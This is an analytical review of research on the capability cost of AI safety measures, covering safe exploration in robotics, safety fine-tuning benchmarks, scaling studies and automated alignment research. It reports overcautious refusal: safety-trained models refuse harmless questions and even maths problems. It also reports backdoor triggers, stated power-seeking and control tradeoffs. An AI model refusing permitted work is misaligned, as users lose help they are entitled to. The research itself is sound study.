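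A richer model of a single task sometimes helps as well. In an experiment in *Transductive Active Learning*, a learner that used the Gaussian process directly, with no slope bound, got past a narrow unsafe barrier that stopped SafeOpt. With such a model, a learner can classify a point as safe without classifying every point on the way to it as safe. But the classification is only as reliable as the model. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) illustrates how a set classified as safe can include unsafe points when the uncertainty bounds are invalid.

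Backup controllers are a different kind of remedy, because they let the learner try things that it cannot show to be safe. SafeOpt treats each trial as all or nothing: once the learner has chosen a setting, it has to accept whatever follows. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, point out that people who run an experiment on a robot can watch it and step in. Their algorithm works in three stages:

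1. It explores around the initial safe policy, as SafeOpt does.
2. It starts the robot from other states to learn where a known policy can still keep it safe.
3. It tries policies from anywhere, including ones that may be unsafe, and switches to a backup policy as soon as the robot gets close to the edge of the states it can recover from.

If the third stage finds a new safe region, the algorithm explores that region in the same way. On the dial, this would mean turning straight to 7 or 8, watching the machine, and turning back at the first sign of trouble.

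In a test on a Furuta pendulum, a pole on a rotating arm that has to keep moving to hold the pole upright, GoSafe spent 20 experiments on the first stage and 100 on the second. It had to interrupt most of the experiments in the third stage, but it eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller than any in the first. The pole never fell in any run. A rival method that tolerates failures found a similarly good controller after only 28 experiments in one run, with 10 failures, and 18 in another, with 7. With a backup, staying safe mostly took more time, whereas SafeOpt never left the first region. The result shows that a safe learner can cross a gap between safe regions, but the gain from crossing was small on this machine, and the test gives little evidence of how much reward usually lies beyond a gap.

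GoSafe is also limited to a reachable set. It is guaranteed to find the best policy only if that policy keeps the robot within states from which the algorithm has learned to recover. If the best policy passes through any other state, GoSafe will interrupt it every time.

The original algorithm also has to divide the robot's possible states into a grid, which becomes impractical beyond about three dimensions. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) avoids the grid by reusing earlier runs. A policy that has carried the robot safely through a state is a safe backup whenever the robot is in that state again. The method performed considerably better than SafeOpt on a robot arm with seven joints, where disconnected safe regions do occur.

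### AI development as an analogy

These results concern dials, pendulums and robots. They apply to successive generations of AI models only by analogy, and none of the guarantees carry over.

The analogy treats each AI system as a setting and each improvement cycle as a move to a new one. The legislation Amodei outlined would apply a rule to every step by checking each new frontier model. If the only route to some safe and very capable system ran through systems that nobody could show to be safe, such a rule would limit capability in a way that a rule about finished systems would not. Developers who began with different designs might also end up with different systems.

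The first problem with the analogy is that nobody knows how to measure the distance between two AI systems in a way that limits how much their risks can differ. A small change in training might change a model's behaviour a great deal. Sukhija and colleagues say that without some regularity of this kind, it is impossible to infer whether a policy is safe before trying it. Safety gates, which accept or reject a system's changes to itself, therefore need some other source of evidence.

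In other respects, AI developers have more freedom than a learner turning a dial. They can study small models, run experiments in closed environments and start again with a new design, without passing through every intermediate step. Yang and colleagues note that safe exploration is unnecessary where a good enough simulator exists. For AI, the value of evidence from small models and closed tests depends on how well it predicts what a more capable system will do in the world. The method of Li and colleagues would likewise fail if the simulator misrepresented the machine.

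Backups carry over only in part from robots to AI models. Sukhija and colleagues assume that the operator can measure the robot's state at short intervals, that the state can't change much between measurements and that harm doesn't accumulate. A developer who can shut down a model in a closed test is in a roughly similar position. Once the model's weights are public or stolen, the developer has no backup to switch to. Harm can also accumulate over many uses that each look acceptable. Sukhija and colleagues exclude cumulative harm because a robot can stay within its limit both before and after the backup takes over and still exceed it in total.

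Finally, the dial's safe settings never change, but the gaps between AI systems can. Safety research can close a gap, much as engineers could make the delivery robot's short route safe enough to use. A gap can also open if people discover new ways to misuse systems that had seemed safe.

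## How much does safety training cost a model's other skills?

Language model developers impose many safety constraints through training. A model first learns its skills and then trains on examples of safe behaviour, such as refusals of harmful requests. Both stages change the same weights, so safety training can damage those skills. Researchers measure the damage by giving the model the same tests before and after safety training.

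### Early losses and a partial cure

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human judgements of the model's answers. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, this lowered the model's scores on some standard language tests, but OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original training text. OpenAI concluded that learning from human feedback did little harm to the model's other skills.

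*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tracked how a small open model's other skills changed over repeated rounds of training. In each round, the model wrote several answers to each prompt and was trained on the one that a scoring model rated highest. As its scores for good behaviour rose, its performance on translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Its common-sense reasoning improved at first and fell only later, so a developer who tested it early would have recorded a gain.

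They then compared several ways to limit the loss, such as stopping early or penalising large changes to the weights. Each preserved some skill but lost some of the improvement in behaviour. The best trade-off came from model averaging, which sets every weight somewhere between its values before and after the training. On two of three benchmarks, it also beat OpenAI's remedy of mixing in old text, even when there was up to four times as much old text as new data.

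A refined version, which averages different layers in different proportions, improved Zephyr-7B-β on every measure. Its reading score rose from 37.5 to 38.9, its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, and its win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%. Part of Zephyr's original loss was therefore unnecessary. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not eliminate such losses. Their main training data rewarded helpfulness as well as harmlessness, so safety training alone may not account for the losses they measured.

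### A thousand safety examples

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Learning to do this often makes a model less safe, so developers add safety training afterwards. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this safety training reduces a model's other skills. The main model tested was s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that other researchers had built from an ordinary Qwen model.

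They trained all of its weights on 1,000 safety examples, going through the set five times. One version used examples from *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which a model reasons at length about a harmful request and then declines it. The other used their own dataset, DirectRefusal, in which the chain of thought is always "I should not answer this question!" followed by a refusal.

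The reasoning tests were AIME24 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH500 (mathematics of mixed difficulty). The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 harmful test questions to which the model gave a harmful answer, as judged by another model.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen model, before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
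| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's average score by more than reasoning training had raised it, leaving the model 8 points below the Qwen model it came from. SafeChain halved the harmful score and lowered the average by 7 points. That smaller loss is less certain because AIME24 has only 30 questions. The model answered nine correctly instead of twelve, and that difference of three questions accounts for nearly half of the drop in the average.

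Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models, using only GPQA to test reasoning.

| Model | GPQA before | GPQA, SafeChain | GPQA, DirectRefusal | Harmful score before | Harmful score, SafeChain | Harmful score, DirectRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.59 | 51.52 | 35.35 | 60.4 | 30.8 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.56 | 54.55 | 40.40 | 50.7 | 42.1 | 6.3 |
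| LIMO32B | 49.49 | 41.41 | 34.85 | 29.5 | 30.5 | 1.2 |

DirectRefusal substantially lowered all three models' scores, but the SafeChain results less clearly show a trade-off between safety and other skills. DeepSeek32B lost 1 point, which is two questions out of 198. Huang and colleagues point out that it also gained less safety than s1.1-32B, and they take this as evidence that the trade-off still holds. LIMO32B doesn't fit that explanation, because it lost 8 points and became no safer.

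They nevertheless describe the trade-off as seemingly unavoidable for models trained in this order. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) likewise includes in its definition that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably" sacrifice general performance. This definition does not establish whether a better method would avoid the loss.

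### The opposite result with SafeChain

Jiang and colleagues reported that training on their SafeChain dataset preserved models' reasoning. To build the dataset, they gave 50,000 prompts to a DeepSeek reasoning model and kept a prompt only if all five of the model's answers were safe, which left about 40,000 examples. They then trained two smaller DeepSeek models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on those examples.

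Across six mathematics and coding tests, the smaller model's average rose from 53.6 to 58.2 and the larger one's from 48.5 to 54.3. Most of the gain came from a few tests with volatile scores. With a single attempt at each question, the larger model went from 5 to 13 correct answers out of 30 on AIME24, while its score on MATH500 fell from 86.6 to 83.2. The results are stronger evidence that the models kept their reasoning ability than that they improved it.

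The contradiction with Huang and colleagues mostly disappears when the models are matched. Jiang and colleagues trained DeepSeek models on text by another DeepSeek model, and when Huang and colleagues did the same, reasoning barely changed. The large losses occurred in models from other families. Huang and colleagues suggest this is probably because safety data does less harm to a model when it resembles the model's own writing.

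The gain in safety was also modest in both studies. In the SafeChain experiment, the smaller model's share of safe answers rose from 36% to 53% on StrongREJECT, a set of requests that violate common usage policies. Jiang and colleagues also trained it on the same prompts with answers by GPT-3.5, an older model that wrote no long chain of thought. This raised the share to 95%, but the score on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, fell from 39.3 to 14.5. The score on HumanEval, another coding test, rose from 39.0 to 62.2.

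### Safety, or the form of the training data?

Huang and colleagues' experiment cannot show whether learning to refuse causes the loss, because DirectRefusal differs from SafeChain in the length of its reasoning, its fixed wording and its origin, as well as in how much safety it produces. A suitable control would train the same model on 1,000 harmless questions with equally short, fixed thoughts, but the researchers did not run one.

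Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, come closer to separating the causes. They kept the training prompts similar and varied the reasoning before each refusal, which was long, short, a fixed checklist of harm categories, or empty. The table gives the average reasoning score, with the percentage of successful attacks in brackets.

| Model | Before | Long | Short | Checklist | Empty |
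|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Qwen-based, 7B | 58.4 (63) | 58.9 (7) | 59.7 (7) | 57.4 (4) | 58.4 (63) |
| DeepSeek, Llama-based, 8B | 47.2 (60) | 41.9 (6) | 42.8 (6) | 45.3 (7) | 44.3 (35) |
| Qwen3, 14B | 80.0 (60) | 76.6 (7) | 77.0 (13) | 79.0 (3) | 66.8 (1) |
| DeepSeek, Qwen-based, 32B | 73.5 (52) | 73.4 (3) | 75.3 (1) | 74.8 (3) | 54.4 (27) |

Short or formulaic reasoning did no more damage than long reasoning, so neither property alone can explain the losses with DirectRefusal. Empty reasoning did much more damage to two of the models. With it, the 32B model's MATH500 score fell from 92.2 to 52.2, but the model was still easier to attack than the versions that had learned to reason before refusing.

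The learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the weights, may matter just as much. Zhang and colleagues settled on a rate one-tenth of Huang and colleagues'. When they raised it, reasoning declined markedly and safety got worse too. Some of the capability loss that Huang and colleagues measured may therefore come from too high a learning rate.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested the size of the change more directly, using the DirectRefusal data. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes a model's original weights and learns a correction limited to a few directions. Even with one direction per weight matrix, their three DeepSeek models became about as safe as they did when all the weights were trained, and they kept most of their reasoning ability. Some scores fell slightly, and others rose.

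They explain this with a simplified linear model that has learned one task and then trains on another. On the new data, the weights that serve the old task contribute only noise, so full training removes them. The old task's error then becomes at least as large as if the model always answered zero. If a correction with r directions is enough to learn the new task, the error on the old task is at most about

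C · (r − s) / D

where s is the number of directions the new task needs, D measures how many directions the old skill is spread over, and C is the error of always answering zero. A small correction does little harm if refusing is simple and the old skill is complex. This would explain why the method protected reasoning but worked poorly on a small model whose main skill was following instructions.

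Two other studies also suggest that gains in safety don't cause the loss of other skills. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), training on refusals lowered every model's score on grade-school mathematics and made the models easier to attack. Removing ambiguous refusals from the data restored much of the lost safety but not the mathematics scores.

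*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examines the reverse case, where ordinary training weakens safety. Models trained on harmless answers written by humans became considerably more harmful, while models trained on their own answers to the same questions changed much less. Training on unfamiliar text seems to disturb whatever a model learned before, whether safety or mathematics.

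### Safety data in the model's own words

If unfamiliar text causes the damage, rewriting the safety data in the model's own style should reduce it. Xie, Huang and colleagues tried this in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (February 2026). They asked the model to restate each example's reasoning and answer in its own words, then trained it on the results. When a restatement was too long or included commentary on the task, they kept the original.

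| Model and data | Reasoning before | Original data | Rewritten data | Safe answers before | Original data | Rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 38.3% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| s1.1-7B, STAR-1 | 57.8 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 38.3% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| s1.1-7B, R1-ACT | 57.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 | 38.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal | 68.4 | 47.0 | 60.1 | 27.6% | 97.0% | 93.9% |

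Two other safety datasets, STAR-1 and R1-ACT, contain longer reasoning than DirectRefusal. Rewriting recovered between a fifth and three quarters of the lost reasoning, so a substantial loss remained in every case. The losses disappeared only when Xie and colleagues combined rewriting with a form of LoRA. The 7B model then scored 59.2 on reasoning and gave safe answers 98.7% of the time. Training on the original data with the same form of LoRA also preserved reasoning but left safety unchanged, so a small update is not always enough to make a model safe.

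Xie and colleagues also varied the share of rewritten examples in a set of 600. As the share rose from none to all, reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%, and the model's answers to mathematics problems became more like those it gave before safety training. They conclude that the change in the model's writing during safety training is a main cause of the lost accuracy. But a model that starts failing at mathematics will write different answers whatever the cause, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the rewriting experiment.

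Some of the measured loss in accuracy may come from refusals rather than lost skill. Xie and colleagues found that the trained models often gave stock responses such as "I should not answer this question". A model that responds this way to a mathematics problem scores zero on it even if it could still solve it. After training on DirectRefusal, the 7B model answered about 50% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions in XSTest, down from 100%. Training on just ten examples caused almost the same drop and raised the share of safe answers from 38% to 89%. Models evidently need very little data to learn to refuse, but more to learn which questions they should refuse.

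### Rewards for safety and reasoning together

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, reported a method based on reinforcement learning. After a brief warm-up on 100 examples, the model practises on harmful prompts, and another model grades each response on four points:

- whether the reasoning assesses the risk
- whether the whole response is free of harmful content
- whether the reasoning and the answer agree
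- whether the answer offers useful, safe advice

The model also practises mathematics, coding and other subjects in the same run. At each step the method calculates one update that would improve safety, s, and one that would improve reasoning, r. If the two conflict, it removes the part of s that works against r:

s′ = s − (s · r / ‖r‖²) r, whenever s · r < 0

For example, if the safety update s is (1, −1) and the reasoning update r is (0, 1), then the adjusted safety update s′ is (1, 0), which no longer opposes r. This protects reasoning only approximately, because the calculation treats each step's effect as linear, and the errors can add up over many large steps.

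The table shows the average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and the share of safe responses to WildJailbreak, a set of prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

| DeepSeek model | General skills before | After | Safe responses before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.9 | 47.4 | 56.0% | 98.0% |
| 7B | 65.5 | 64.8 | 53.2% | 98.4% |
| 14B | 73.4 | 73.8 | 56.0% | 100.0% |

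The averages hardly changed, but some individual scores fell. The 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench dropped from 39.8 to 33.7, and the 14B model lost 3 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Sun and colleagues also applied the method to the 671B-parameter DeepSeek-R1, whose MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

Because the models were also trained on mathematics and coding, these figures show the net effect of safety training and extra skills training. A model given only the extra skills training might have scored even higher. When Sun and colleagues left out the skills training for the 7B model, it scored 90.6 on MATH500, compared with 92.8 before any training and 93.1 with the full method. Removing only the correction for conflicting updates also gave 90.6. For mathematics, the skills training and the correction together therefore added about 2.5 points, and without them the score fell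 only 2.2 points from where it started.

The larger harm was an increase in wrongful refusals. On three sets of harmless but suspicious-looking questions, the original 7B model refused 5% on average, while the version whose safety scores appear in the table refused 48%. Adding harmless questions to the training reduced this to 22% but also lowered the model's average safety score from 99.0 to 96.1. Sun and colleagues define the safety tax as a drop in reasoning performance, so their claim to have effectively eliminated it doesn't cover these refusals, although the model is also less capable for a user whose legitimate question about poisons it refuses to answer.

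### What frontier developers leave out

Apart from the InstructGPT results, this evidence comes from models with public weights, which outsiders can retrain. System cards, the documents that developers release with new models, generally give test scores for the finished model. To show how much safety training weakens other skills, a developer would have to publish the same scores for a copy without safety training, and preferably for another copy given the same amount of training on harmless material instead. Frontier developers do not normally publish either comparison.

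The training stages can be hard to separate even inside a company. Huang and colleagues quote DeepSeek's report on R1, which describes a final round of training meant to make the model more helpful and harmless while also refining its reasoning. If reasoning scores rose in that round, the gain could hide a loss from the safety part. Sun and colleagues started from the released R1, so their 671-billion-parameter experiment measured only the loss from adding more safety training to a model that already had some.

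These studies also report losses in test points, which is the wrong unit for predicting delays. Leike preferred to measure the performance tax in extra computing. A developer might need a week of further training to win back seven points on a reasoning test, or much longer.

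## Does the cost shrink or grow as models become more capable?

Leike warned that the performance lost to safety constraints could compound if the next generation of models lost much more than the current one. Researchers can't tell whether that happens by measuring a single model, so they have compared models of different sizes.

### Small models lost skills and large ones did not

In the earliest results, larger models lost less capability. Askell and colleagues tested their prompt of example conversations on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The small models typically did worse on language and coding tests with the prompt than without it, presumably because it confused them. The large ones scored about the same either way.

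*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported a similar pattern for training on human feedback, which, unlike prompting, changes a model's weights. Small models scored worse on a wide variety of tests after the training. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored better on questions without worked examples and about the same on questions with a few. The training probably helped the large models recognise what kind of answer a question needed, which worked examples would already have shown them.

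However, large models can still lose capability from some kinds of safety training. Huang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on blunt refusals, and its reasoning accuracy fell by 31 points.

### Newer tests at several sizes

Recent studies of further training in general differ on whether larger models forget less. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted the questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, correcting for lucky guesses. Training models to follow instructions caused less forgetting in larger models. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, trained seven models with 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal and medical material and found no consistent link between size and forgetting.

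Unlearning, which removes chosen knowledge from a model, is closer to a safety constraint because developers could use it to remove dangerous knowledge. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), models of different sizes forgot a similar amount, but the larger ones kept more of their other abilities. The researchers had first taught the models the material they later removed, and recently learned material may be easier to remove separately than knowledge from a model's original training.

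*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared the test scores of 63 base models, which have not yet been trained to behave as assistants. Among the smaller models in most families, better reasoning went with lower truthfulness, but above a certain size the two rose together. That size ranged from 0.12 billion parameters in one family to 7 billion in another, and some families trained on carefully selected data showed no conflict at any size. Data may therefore matter as much as size. But these are correlations across models, so they don't show how much reasoning ability a particular model would lose if it were trained to be more truthful.

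*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) studied size more directly, by measuring the training compute needed to correct a given fault in models of different sizes. Canale assumes that this compute grows as N^α, where N is the number of parameters. If a developer's budget is proportional to model size, the correction takes up a shrinking share of it when α is below 1 and a growing share when α is above 1.

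| Fault | Model sizes | Estimated α | Range of uncertainty | Compute needed for a model 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 0.5B–72B | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | 0.9 times |
| Stated desire for power, wealth or survival | 0.5B–72B | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | 3.0 times |
| Agreeing with the user's opinions | 0.5B–72B | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | 7.8 times |
| Planted hidden behaviour, trigger known | 0.5B–14B | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | 10.2 times |
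| Weakness to attacks (text classifiers) | 14M–2.8B | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | 4.0 times |

The result for false answers is due in large part to the larger models giving fewer false answers before the correction. When Canale changed the target from a fixed error rate to half of each model's starting rate, the estimate of α, measured the same way for both targets, rose from 0.09 to 0.57.

The estimates of α also rose with model size. For models with at least 7 billion parameters, α was about 0.6 for both false answers and stated desires, and at 72 billion it was close to 1, though with wide margins of error. Canale proves that α must rise with size if the total effort is a sum of parts that grow at different rates. A part that grows as N^0.4 can dominate in small models while a part that grows as N^1.2 is still too small to notice, but the faster-growing part eventually becomes larger. Experiments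 on small models would then underestimate the effort that larger models require.

The smallest model fits the older pattern. It lost general knowledge during the correction, and in six runs on false answers and stated desires, it met its target only once without losing more than 2 points. For the other models, Canale's figures measure how much training a correction takes, not how much skill the model loses.

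The planted behaviour was a fixed hostile reply to a trigger phrase. When the training data included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every model size. When the data did not include the trigger, 4,096 examples removed it at only one of five sizes. A developer could therefore find known faults increasingly easy to correct while an unknown fault remained.

### Safety and skills as directions

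*What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) proposes a theory of when a larger model should lose less capability to safety constraints. A language model represents text internally as lists of numbers, and the length of each list, d, is the model's width. Each list is a point in a space with d dimensions. Some concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. For example, moving a point in one direction makes the model more likely to refuse a request.

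Young assumes that safety and each skill correspond to directions in the model's representation space, v for safety and c for a given skill, both of length 1. Training moves the model's internal representation by δ, whose length is at most B. The gain in safety is the component of δ along v, and the change in skill is the component along c. If v and c are at right angles, training can improve safety without affecting the skill.

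The tax rate, τ, is the square of the length of v's projection onto the space that all the skill directions span. With only one skill, at an angle α to safety, τ = cos² α. (This α is unrelated to Canale's.) The largest safety gain, ΔS, for a given change in skill, ΔC, is then

ΔS = ΔC · cos α + sin α · √(B² − ΔC²)

Suppose B is 1 and the angle is 60 degrees, so τ is 0.25. If the skill must not change, the largest safety gain is sin 60°, or 0.87, compared with 1 if the skill may change freely. With many skills, the largest gain that leaves them all unchanged is B√(1 − τ). A τ of 0.1 reduces the possible safety gain by about 5%, and a τ of 0.01 by about 0.5%.

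Young splits τ into two parts:

τ ≈ τ₀ + m′/d

The first part, τ₀, comes from skills that are inherently related to safety, and a wider model does not reduce it. Young suggests persuasive writing as an example, because persuasion and manipulation both require working out what the reader believes and which framing will move them. Knowledge of chemistry may similarly overlap with knowledge of how to make dangerous compounds.

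The second part comes from m′ skills that are unrelated to safety but overlap with it by chance, because the model has to fit many concepts into a limited number of dimensions. The squares of v's components along d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/d. A random direction has the same average squared overlap with v, so m′ random directions contribute about m′/d in total.

The table starts with 100 unrelated skills at a width of 1,000 and shows the value of m′/d as the model gets wider.

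| Width | Still 100 skills | Skills grow with the square root of width | Skills grow in step with width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Widening a model therefore helps only if its number of skills grows more slowly than its width, and the theory doesn't predict whether it will. Width also grows slowly relative to parameter count. Askell and colleagues kept their models' proportions fixed, so the number of parameters rose roughly with the cube of the width. Their largest model had about 4,000 times as many parameters as their smallest but was only 16 times as wide. At those proportions, cutting m′/d to a tenth would take about 1,000 times as many parameters, even if the model gained no new skills.

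### Problems with the theory

τ is a square, so it can't distinguish a skill that safety training harms from one that it improves. At an angle of zero, where the two directions coincide, Young describes the trade-off as linear and unavoidable. But the equation then becomes ΔS = ΔC, which means that safety and skill rise together. The real conflict is at 180 degrees, where ΔS = −ΔC. In both cases τ is 1.

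The same thing happens at intermediate angles. τ is 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees, but moving one unit along the safety direction raises the skill by 0.5 at 60 degrees and lowers it by 0.5 at 120. τ therefore measures how closely safety and a skill are connected. It is a cost in both cases only if the skill must stay exactly the same, and developers rarely mind if a skill improves. Young derives a separate result in which improving a skill also helps safety, but τ alone is not enough to tell when that result applies.

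Young also predicts that each skill will decline in proportion to its τ, but under the theory's own equations, a move straight along the safety direction changes a skill in proportion to cos α. A skill with four times the τ should therefore change only twice as much, and it may improve. If unrelated skills point in random directions, about half of them should improve. The typical side effect on each skill would still shrink as the model got wider, but in proportion to 1/√d, so a tenfold increase in width would cut it by about two thirds.

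Real models may not fit Young's assumptions, and the paper reports no experiments. Young treats concepts as straight lines, considers only small changes to a model and averages over its inputs. Young acknowledges these limits and adds that protecting a model against deliberate attacks probably reduces its capability more than the theory implies.

Some evidence suggests that the capability loss varies as much between tasks as Young expects. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that training on preference data lowered accuracy by 0.55 points on extracting information, 3.52 on producing JSON and 30.16 on a routing task. The size of the loss roughly followed how well each task's format matched the training data, which could explain the pattern without any deep connection between safety and skill. To test Young's theory, researchers would have to measure the overlaps before training, use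 them to predict the losses, and repeat the comparison in models of several widths.

### A cost that rises and then falls

How Cotton-Barratt's safety tax changes over time depends on the problem. It can fall almost to zero once a problem is solved, as it did when error-correcting codes dealt with noisy communication lines. It can also continue indefinitely, as in computer security, where each advance in the technology creates new ways to attack. Many problems need a large early effort followed by a smaller permanent one.

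For a mixed problem, the peak cost may matter more than the average. Suppose safety requires spending equal to 5% of the capability budget now, 50% at some intermediate level of capability, and 10% after that. A developer willing to spend at most 20% would fund enough safety work at the first and last stages but not at the intermediate one. It would have to stop before the peak until somebody found a cheaper method, or continue with too little safety work.

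The required spending also depends on how much risk people will accept. Each level of risk has its own curve, and the curves are far apart when nobody knows how hard the safety problem is. In that case, a developer that spends 20% on safety might be well protected or barely protected.

Cotton-Barratt argues that AI differs from most technologies because it can do research on its own capabilities and safety. Developers will need to spend relatively more on safety if AI automates capability research first, and less if it automates safety research first. He expects the relative spending needed to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat better than people at most intellectual work. Earlier systems would have fewer ways to cause an existential catastrophe, and researchers would have more practice and better theory by the time much stronger systems arrived. In between,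 AI might be excellent at capability research, where success is easier to measure, but not yet at safety research.

This forecast is based on judgement, and several parts could be wrong. Safety research might speed up first, or a new kind of AI might make earlier safety methods useless. His expectation of a low cost at the end also depends on people eventually being able to design AI systems that think safely without much supervision.

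### AI agents as safety researchers

An experiment from August 2026 suggests that AI can already automate some safety work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to reduce, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and shared the results. They could not copy answers from a stronger model.

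For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Human researchers submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea for each one, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. The comparison favoured the agents, because the 28 humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher.

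The researchers rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's scores on MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) or IFEval (following instructions). For three of the seven faults, none of the human ideas both passed this check and improved safety.

The check could still miss substantial losses. A method failed only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of the tests fell entirely below the original model's. If both intervals extended three points either way, a model could lose almost six points and still pass. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may also harm skills they did not test. Thede and colleagues found such a loss after training an 80-billion-parameter model on legal data. Its scores on IFEval and a harder version of MMLU rose slightly, but its reliability across languages fell by 16.4%. The tests could also miss harm to creative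 writing. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions fell further short of professional writers' unpredictability than their base models did.

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. In the best result, the early version trained on only about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already had some alignment training, so the 65% was not due to Sonnet 5's data alone.

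These results mostly concern the money and labour spent on safety, which Leike called development taxes. They are weaker evidence that the finished model loses less skill. They also cover faults that researchers can measure quickly. Chen and colleagues warn that some harder faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so each test of a fix would take far longer. Safety could then improve more slowly than capability, as in Cotton-Barratt's middle period.

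Mistakes in automated research could also hide the true cost. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research involves vague tasks whose results are hard to check, so AI researchers could make systematic errors that neither they nor humans notice. A developer might then believe it had made the next model safe at little cost when the model was still unsafe.

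### Paying only for the dangerous tasks

Even excellent research is unlikely to eliminate the performance lost to safety measures. A developer can nearly always test a system for longer, give it less access to the outside world or have people approve more of its actions, and each precaution makes the system somewhat safer but somewhat slower or less useful. A safety limit only removes options, so a system that ignores it can usually achieve more. A method that involves a trade-off can therefore still be a success if it adds enough safety for the performance lost. The remaining loss could be very small, and could keep shrinking as models improve.

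Developers can reduce the cost of safety constraints by using expensive safeguards only where a mistake could be catastrophic. Suppose a safeguard makes a task 100 times as expensive, perhaps because several separately vetted models have to check every step. If all tasks otherwise cost the same, applying it to every task would multiply total costs by 100, but applying it to one in a thousand would raise them by only 9.9%.

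Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes developers who will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety and choose the measures that provide the most safety within that limit. Such developers should find concentrated safeguards attractive, although the post cautions that real developers may not choose this way.

The saving depends on recognising the dangerous tasks. An attacker might split one into steps that each look harmless, and a developer that widens the category as a precaution soon loses the saving. Applying the safeguard to 1% of tasks instead of 0.1% nearly doubles total costs. The saving would also shrink if more capable models took on more work that could cause a catastrophe, even if the safeguard itself became no more expensive.

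Developing the next frontier model is one of the clearest candidates for extra protection, so a safeguard that adds 10% to a company's total costs could make part of its capability research 100 times as expensive. Customers would barely notice, but the next improvement cycle could take much longer.

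## Do the costs add up when capability training and safety training alternate?

Safety training can weaken a model's skills, and skills training can weaken its safety. In the main experiment by Huang and colleagues, reasoning training raised the model's harmful score from 16.7 to 60.4, so the safety work had to start again.

Over the full cycle of reasoning training followed by safety training, the average reasoning score rose from 40.76 to 56.31 with SafeChain but fell to 32.49 with DirectRefusal. But the SafeChain model gave nearly twice as many harmful answers as the original model, so neither cycle left the model both more capable and safer.

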